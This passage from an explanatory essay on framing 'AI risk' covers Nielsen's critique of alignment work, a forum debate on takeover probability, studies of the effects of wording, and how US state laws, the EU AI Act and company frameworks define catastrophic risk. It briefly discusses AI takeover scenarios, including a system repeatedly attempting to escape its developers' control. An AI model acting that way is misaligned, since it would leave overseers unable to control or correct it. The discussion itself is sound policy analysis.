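He supports the first two steps with the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start the present race between companies. This account is plausible, but it leaves open how much later the race would have begun without the method, since companies had strong reasons to find another way to make their chatbots polite.

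He also compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but if she works on nothing else, she will have strong arms and still swim slowly. He likewise regards alignment as a subsidiary goal and safety as the main one. A system's safety also depends on its surroundings, just as a city's fire safety depends on more than how safe its matches are.

In the previous section's invented example, takeover accounts for 8 percentage points of risk this century, and the pathogen, the new weapon and the war together account for 9. Suppose an advance in alignment removes a quarter of the takeover risk, or 2 points. It does net harm only if the faster progress it causes raises the other three risks from 9 points to more than 11. Nobody has measured how much such an advance would lower takeover risk or raise the other risks.

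Nielsen also argues that even if alignment work does no net harm, it will get done whether or not one more idealistic researcher joins in, because AI companies need it for their products and pay for it. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to pay for arms control or pandemic prevention. He therefore advises people to ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds up capacity elsewhere. He says he does not know what would be enough and very much hopes he is wrong about alignment work.

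One commenter on a repost of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had achieved fission, and biologists have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it, so a superintelligent system should be able to foresee such dangers too. If this worked, alignment would help with dangerous new weapons as well as AI takeover. But foresight did not prevent the atomic bomb, and the restriction would have to apply to every capable system, including those that armed forces build for themselves.

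Another commenter argued that treaties and defences only delay the danger, and that only an aligned superintelligence could keep the world safe permanently. A third accepted that AI can be dangerous whether or not people control it, but thought that the right response still depends on whether they can. If people can control superintelligence, companies and countries should coordinate its development. If they can't, the choice is to not build it or to find a way to live alongside it.

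Steven Byrnes raised the case of a "singleton", a single system or organisation that ends up in charge of everything. If one is coming, its goals will decide the future, so alignment is the goal. In a postscript of June 2025, Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market supplies it well. He added that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely, but has also made it arrive sooner if it arrives at all.

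Nielsen's argument is strongest for the new weapon and the war, which better alignment in the ordinary sense would not prevent, although neither is his main example.

### Whether takeover comes before everything else

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar view about priorities by a different argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they warn that being a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably a mistake, because fast technological progress would raise many problems besides misalignment. When they announced the paper on a forum, Greg Colbourn replied that AI takeover "trumps all the others". He believes that superintelligence will take over by default and that nobody has shown alignment is possible even in principle. Most of the other problems can arise only if people are still in charge, so on his view they will hardly ever arise. He puts the chance of takeover, given superintelligence,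 at about 90%, and wants a global moratorium.

Moorhouse agreed that a takeover would make the other problems irrelevant, but did not think all effort should go into preventing one. Moorhouse's analogy was that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the preparations, yet couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn found the comparison absurd because car crashes are unlikely. In his version, one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be fatal.

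The analogies rest on a calculation in which Moorhouse compares someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely with someone who thinks it is 1% likely. If they agree on everything else, the first person values work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. Work on other problems matters only if there is no takeover, so the first person values it 40/99, or about 0.4, times as highly. Their disagreement about other work is therefore modest compared with their disagreement about takeover work. Colbourn replied that with his own takeover estimate of 90%, the 0.4 falls to 0.1.

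This comparison between two people doesn't tell either of them how to divide their time. For that we also need q, the chance of some other catastrophe in futures without a takeover. If p is the chance of takeover, work against takeover addresses a risk of p and other work addresses a risk of (1 − p) × q. The two are equally valuable when a year of other work removes a larger share of its risk than a year of takeover work does, by a factor of

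p / ((1 − p) × q).

The table uses an invented q of 10%.

| Chance of takeover | How many times as effective other work must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 90% | 90 |

Someone who thinks takeover is 10% likely should thus be almost indifferent between the two kinds of work if they are equally effective. For someone who thinks it is 60% likely, if a year of alignment research removes 1% of the takeover risk, a year of work on treaties would have to remove 15% of the other risk to do as much good. These figures hold only if all the catastrophes are equally bad. The factor of 15 would be higher for anyone who thinks humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from a takeover.

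The order of events could make this ratio much lower. The formula assumes that the risk of takeover comes first, but AI well short of superintelligence might speed up research enough to produce the new weapon before then. If the 10% risk comes before the 90% risk, other work addresses 10 points and takeover work addresses 81 (90% of the remaining 90). Other work then has to be about eight times as effective, instead of ninety. This is also a problem for Colbourn's view that a ban on superintelligence would make the other work redundant, because the new-weapon risk would remain if the ban let weaker systems keep speeding up physics and chemistry.

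Much of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable alignment has to be. Colbourn wants "13 9s" of safety, or roughly one failure in ten trillion, because AI systems will act so many times. Another commenter, Sharmake, thought one or two nines might be enough. He argued that a system would get perhaps hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, far fewer than Colbourn supposes, and that developers who caught one attempt would learn how to stop the next. Someone who agrees with Sharmake would put p much lower and move several rows up the table.

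### The work that each name favours

A name suggests which cases to think about, and the five cases call for different work, though a name doesn't force anyone to choose a particular project.

| Kind of work | Cases it could help with | Name or framing that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Takeover | "AI risk" in the narrow sense |
| Biodefence, such as screening DNA orders | Pathogen | Misuse, or Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" |
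| Slower AI development | All five, at least for a time | "AI risk" in the broad sense |
| Faster institutions, such as quicker arms talks | New weapon, war, perhaps displacement | "Growth-driven risk" |

People who disagree about other things support slower development. Colbourn wants it because he expects a takeover, and Nielsen includes a pause among the kinds of work he recommends. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the intelligence explosion to give decision-makers more time to react, though Moorhouse conceded that they might have emphasised pausing more.

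One proposal, though, looks helpful or harmful depending on which danger is considered the main one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that progress is spread over more years, with a lower peak speed, and society has more time to respond. This makes good sense if the main danger is that change will be too fast for institutions to keep up. Colbourn said it sounded "terrible and reckless", because nobody knows at what point AI systems will begin to improve themselves rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that the proposal would be reckless if it set off that process early.

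Few people would object to making institutions faster, but few think of it as work on AI. A diplomat who shortens the time it takes to negotiate an inspection agreement may do more to reduce the danger from the new weapon than an alignment researcher does. But she is unlikely to see her work described as "AI safety", or to apply for a foundation's grants under that heading.

### Whether different words change people's minds

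All this assumes that names influence what people think. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and most of them tested something other than a name for a risk.

The clearest evidence that single words matter comes from two experiments on software that makes decisions about people, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 397 people were each given one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, controllable and familiar the thing sounded, among other properties, and whether it would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather. In the second, 622 people read a short story in which a system or a human manager either assigned an employee maintenance work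 or evaluated his performance. The stories differed only in the task and the name of the decision-maker.

The terms affected how people perceived the systems, such as how complex they seemed, and how people evaluated them, such as how much they trusted them. The groups were small, with about 40 people per term in the first experiment and about 44 per combination of term and task in the second. The participants also knew almost nothing about the system except its name, and a name probably has the most influence when people know so little else. A reader who gets a full explanation of how an AI boom could lead to war has much more information.

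Research on climate change shows that the effect of a name can depend on who hears it. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global warming" or "climate change"?*, asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it one or the other. Among Republicans, 60.2% said yes to "climate change" but only 44.0% to "global warming". Among Democrats, the figures were 86.4% and 86.9%. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024), in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, compared five terms among 5,137 Americans and found that the stronger terms "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" had no advantage over the more familiar ones. These results may not carry over to growth-driven risk, because hardly anyone has heard of it and no political party has adopted or attacked the term.

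*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent experiment on language about AI, found that wording made little difference to readers' views of AI. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got versions with humanlike language, such as a statement that nobody understands how the models "think". The other half got versions that referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much the two groups' answers changed.

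Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that humanlike language makes no difference, and the other result was inconclusive. The outcomes included whether people might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. The study could have missed a very small effect with a sample of 815 (which included the 97 people in the next group), and a single reading can't show what years of exposure would do.

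Those 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI instead. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, though the questions on testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. An alarming text can apparently make people think worse of AI in general without convincing them of a particular route to disaster.

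A public event at Harvard in March 2026 also changed its audience's views of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people completed the same survey before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

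The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so we can infer little about the general public from the size of the change. Some people may also have adjusted their answers to the mood of the room. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more informative, and it fits Field's finding that experts' views hardly changed after they read a short text about AI.

Field's survey also comes closest to comparing growth-driven with AI-caused danger. He randomly assigned each expert one of four texts: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about powerful technologies other than AI; a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They found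 Russell's text the most convincing, but the texts' effects on their beliefs did not differ significantly.

This is weak evidence that the framing doesn't matter. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of final answers would reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly one point on the five-point scale. The texts differed in author, style and argument as well as in the danger they described. The statements were all about AI, so if Joy's text made an expert more afraid of new weapons, the expert had no way to report it.

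No published experiment seems to have directly compared growth-driven with AI-caused wording. A suitable one would give every participant the same description of a war and change only the label, for example "AI risk", "indirect AI risk", "growth-driven risk" or no label at all. Participants would then say which of several other cases belong under the same label, how likely such a catastrophe is, and whether money should go to alignment, biodefence or diplomacy. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, would take about 400 people per label. Half of each group could read a definition first, to test whether it removes any effect of the label.

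### Advice for three kinds of reader

Specialists should not expect a better name to win over people who disagree. The experiments suggest that explaining how growth could lead to war will do more to persuade people than renaming the risk, especially among colleagues who already have firm views. In a paper about priorities, it helps to state the assumed chance of takeover and whether other disasters could come first, since those two assumptions can change the answer tenfold. Specialists who write for outsiders should probably use "advanced AI" instead of "superintelligence" where it will do, and explain how advanced they mean, because "superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people.

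Officials who receive a proposal to reduce "AI risk" can ask what it would do in each of the five cases. A plan that only tests AI models may be a good one for the takeover and the pathogen, but someone else will have to deal with the war, probably in a foreign ministry whose staff don't see themselves as working on AI. Officials can also ask how long that ministry takes to negotiate an agreement and whether it could do so in a tenth of the time.

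Newcomers should find out which catastrophe a writer means before deciding whether they believe in "AI risk". Someone who can't imagine an AI seeking power may still have good reason to worry about a weapon that AI helped to invent. Likewise, a convincing story about two frightened governments is not evidence that an AI system will one day take control from both of them, and that claim needs a separate argument.

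## How laws and company policies word the link to AI

Which of the five cases a law covers depends on the few words in its text that connect an AI model to a harm. This wording clearly covers the pathogen in every law discussed here, but mostly does not cover the new weapon.

### One definition in three American states

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes large AI developers publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". A risk has to meet four conditions to count:

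1. It is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage to property.
4. The harm arises from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of three things. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

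The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same causal wording, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

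None of the three laws defines "materially contribute". In ordinary English the phrase is broad, because a contributor need not be the only or main cause. The fourth condition excludes the war case. Without that condition, the phrase could cover it, since an AI boom that leaves one country about to overtake another contributes to the attack that follows.

The definition covers the takeover because the system evades its developer's control. It also covers the pathogen because the model gives expert-level help in creating a biological weapon. The words "creation or release" presuppose that somebody will release the weapon, so the definition still applies despite the group's free choice, which would break the causal chain in Hart and Honoré's theory.

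There is an exception for information that people can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a limited counterfactual test. If the group could have copied the design from a journal, the developer's model doesn't count as the source of the risk. But other foundation models don't count as alternative sources. Suppose two companies' models would both have helped. Under a simple but-for test, neither company made a difference, because the group would have used the other's model, but the exception doesn't let either company use that as an excuse.

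The new weapon fails the fourth condition for two reasons. First, AI sped up physics and chemistry in general and people later built the weapon from the results, so it would be hard to argue that a model gave expert help in creating it. Second, a weapon built by placing molecules exactly may not be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, the only kinds listed. In that case, even a model that designed the entire weapon would not meet the first of the three descriptions. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which might apply if the United States were one of the countries that built or used the weapon.

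The war case does not qualify because no model does anything on the list. Displacement does not qualify either, because it has no single incident. Also, running a company lawfully is neither a crime nor an escape, however little human oversight there is.

In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature expects AI to "catalyze innovation" in medicine, climate science and other fields, and treats faster technology only as a benefit. It says the dangers come "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", the familiar division into misuse and accidents. New York's findings omit that phrase and mention only capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks, but this doesn't make the law's definition any wider.

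### What small changes in wording would do

A summary can easily lose the definition's structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists four things a frontier model could do, joined by "or". The first is to contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The other three are the acts in the fourth condition. Read literally, this list would include the war, since contributing to the deaths would be enough. The statute counts such harm only if it comes about through one of the three acts.

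An earlier draft of SB 53 was less strict about how long the events causing the harm could last. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Ten years of AI-run research might well be a course of conduct. Whether the draft would then have covered the new weapon depends on which capabilities it treated as dangerous.

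New York's law originally used a stricter causal test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the earlier example, an AI boom raises the chance of nuclear war over a decade from 1% to 10%. That tenfold increase is surely a material contribution, but at 10%, war is still not a probable consequence of the boom.

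If a legislature kept the first three conditions and deleted the fourth, the new weapon and the war would arguably be catastrophic risks under the law, provided they were foreseeable. But the law could then also cover ordinary products such as motorcycles. If a frontier model helped to design a cheap motorcycle that sold in the millions, the model's developer could foresee that more than 50 riders would die on it, and would have contributed to their deaths. The list of acts excludes such cases. A much higher threshold, say ten million deaths, would also exclude the motorcycle but could still cover the war.

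### "Specific to" and "stemming from" in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions as they stood in May 2026, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or society as a whole. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition does not list acts or refer to a single incident. Regulation 2026/1744 has since amended the Act. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* highlights later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions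 and more enforcement powers for the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission.

The takeover and the pathogen both count as systemic risks in EU law, provided that only very advanced models could do what the models in those cases do. The International AI Safety Report classifies the pathogen under malicious use, not systemic risks.

Whether the Act's wording covers the new weapon depends partly on how a regulator reads "specific to". The danger could be described as specific to the weapon, since states would have acquired it by 2090 anyway. It could also be described as specific to AI, since a war with this weapon before 2050 is possible only because advanced models sped up the research. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Act does not specify which one a regulator should use. The term "value chain" is also hard to apply. It normally means the route from a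 model to the products that companies build on it, and a discovery that passes from an AI-run laboratory to an arms factory doesn't obviously follow that route.

The war is even harder to fit, because its weapons predate the models and the danger depends on how the boom is shared between countries. Displacement fits better than it does in the American laws, because its effects fall on society as a whole and spread through the products of thousands of firms.

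The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the definition into a procedure, under which companies that sign the code agree to identify "the systemic risks stemming from the model". "Stemming from" is a very loose causal phrase. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the list of risks always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first covers pathogens and the second covers AI takeover. An example policy by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, follows the code and describes the first category as risks from "enabling" attacks or accidents, which treats AI mainly as an instrument.

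Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from broad types of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Under public security, a company could reasonably list "our models may advance weapons research faster than states can agree on controls". It would then have to analyse the risk's nature and sources, decide whether the risk stems from the model and, if it does, develop scenarios for it.

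The company doesn't have to consider this, but the AI Office could prompt it to, because signatories must take account of relevant information the Office sends them. Some of the code's recitals also favour a wide reading. One cites the precautionary principle and calls on companies to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they look for risks. But another refers doubts about the types of risk back to the Act's definition, so a company could still object that the danger isn't "specific to" its model's capabilities.

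The AI Act uses an even broader causal phrase in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to property or certain other outcomes. The word "indirectly" may not be enough to cover the new weapon, because the causal chain has to begin with something that counts as an incident or malfunction, and the systems that sped up chemistry worked as intended.

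| Wording | Takeover | Pathogen | New weapon | War | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: "materially contribute", through one of three acts | Yes | Yes | No, unless a model directly helped to create a listed weapon | No | No |
| EU AI Act: "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable |
| EU code: "stemming from the model" | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable |
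| EU serious incident: "directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |

These are interpretations of the texts, not court rulings. A single piece of guidance from the AI Office could change the entries marked "arguable".

### Policies that treat speed as a hazard

The code asks companies to estimate when their models will become more dangerous than any they already have. Two AI companies have gone further and set thresholds for the pace of AI progress.

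The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. A sign of this would be either an agent better than any human research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

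OpenAI's stated reason is that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, could appear faster than its oversight could identify and deal with them. This is the familiar argument that institutions keep working at their old pace while technology speeds up, applied to the company's own safety process and its next AI model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was similar at first. The May 2025 version set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at AI progress accelerating to roughly two years' worth in one year. The concern was again that AI would advance unpredictably and safeguards would lag behind.

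AI development can speed up without technology in general speeding up, and the reverse is also possible. A model that made AI research five times as fast but was useless in a chemistry laboratory would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold without bringing the new weapon any closer, at least at first. If a model instead made materials science ten times as fast and contributed nothing to AI research, the weapon could arrive decades early while the model stayed below both companies' thresholds for AI research. Although the reason OpenAI gives for its threshold concerns AI, the thresholds are still useful as an early warning, since a company that automates AI research may soon have models that can automate other research too.

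The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, comes much closer to describing growth-driven risk. Its threshold for automated research covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Examples include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI. The danger comes from fast progress in a field and doesn't require a model to misbehave or help a criminal. This fits the new-weapon case well. It also covers much of the war case, where the whole problem is the balance of power, although a boom could frighten a rival even if no single field met the threshold.

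Company policies can indirectly have legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A threshold for fast progress might therefore become binding once a company includes it in its framework. The company could argue, with fairly good support from the statute's text, that the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk and so doesn't cover anything the company adds about the balance of power.

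### How far a developer's duties should extend

There is a good case for the narrow American definition. A developer can test whether its model helps with a pathogen, train it to refuse, and show an outsider the results, but it can't test whether the model will frighten a foreign government. A broad definition would also change other duties in these laws. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If catastrophic risk included war between great powers, every public remark by a chief executive about AI and geopolitics would need legal review. The Illinois General Assembly's act also requires independent auditors to check each year, from 2028, whether large developers comply, and an auditor has no way to check a company's forecast of a war.

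The wider effects also depend on people the developer doesn't control. In the war case, a treaty, a hotline or a plan to share the gains from the boom would help more than any change a company could make to its model. National governments have to arrange these things, and American states have little say in foreign policy.

However, somebody has to notice the acceleration first, and developers are in the best position to do so because they can see which laboratories use their models and how much faster the work goes. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which is where much AI-run research would happen. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to the three acts, so a company whose models had made ten years of progress in explosives chemistry in one year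 would not have to report it.

A separate clause could require large developers to report how much their models speed up research in each field, and to pass on any sign that a new kind of weapon had become feasible, without making them answerable for the consequences. "Materially contribute" would then cover only harms a developer can prevent, and diplomats would get some warning of the others. However, a list of the fields in which AI is advancing fastest would interest a rival's weapons programme as much as a foreign ministry, so it would probably have to stay confidential.

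California's scheduled review is unlikely to lead to such a change. By January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list does not include "catastrophic risk." New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of its law in annual reports starting in 2028, and the agency in charge in Illinois can do the same from 2029.
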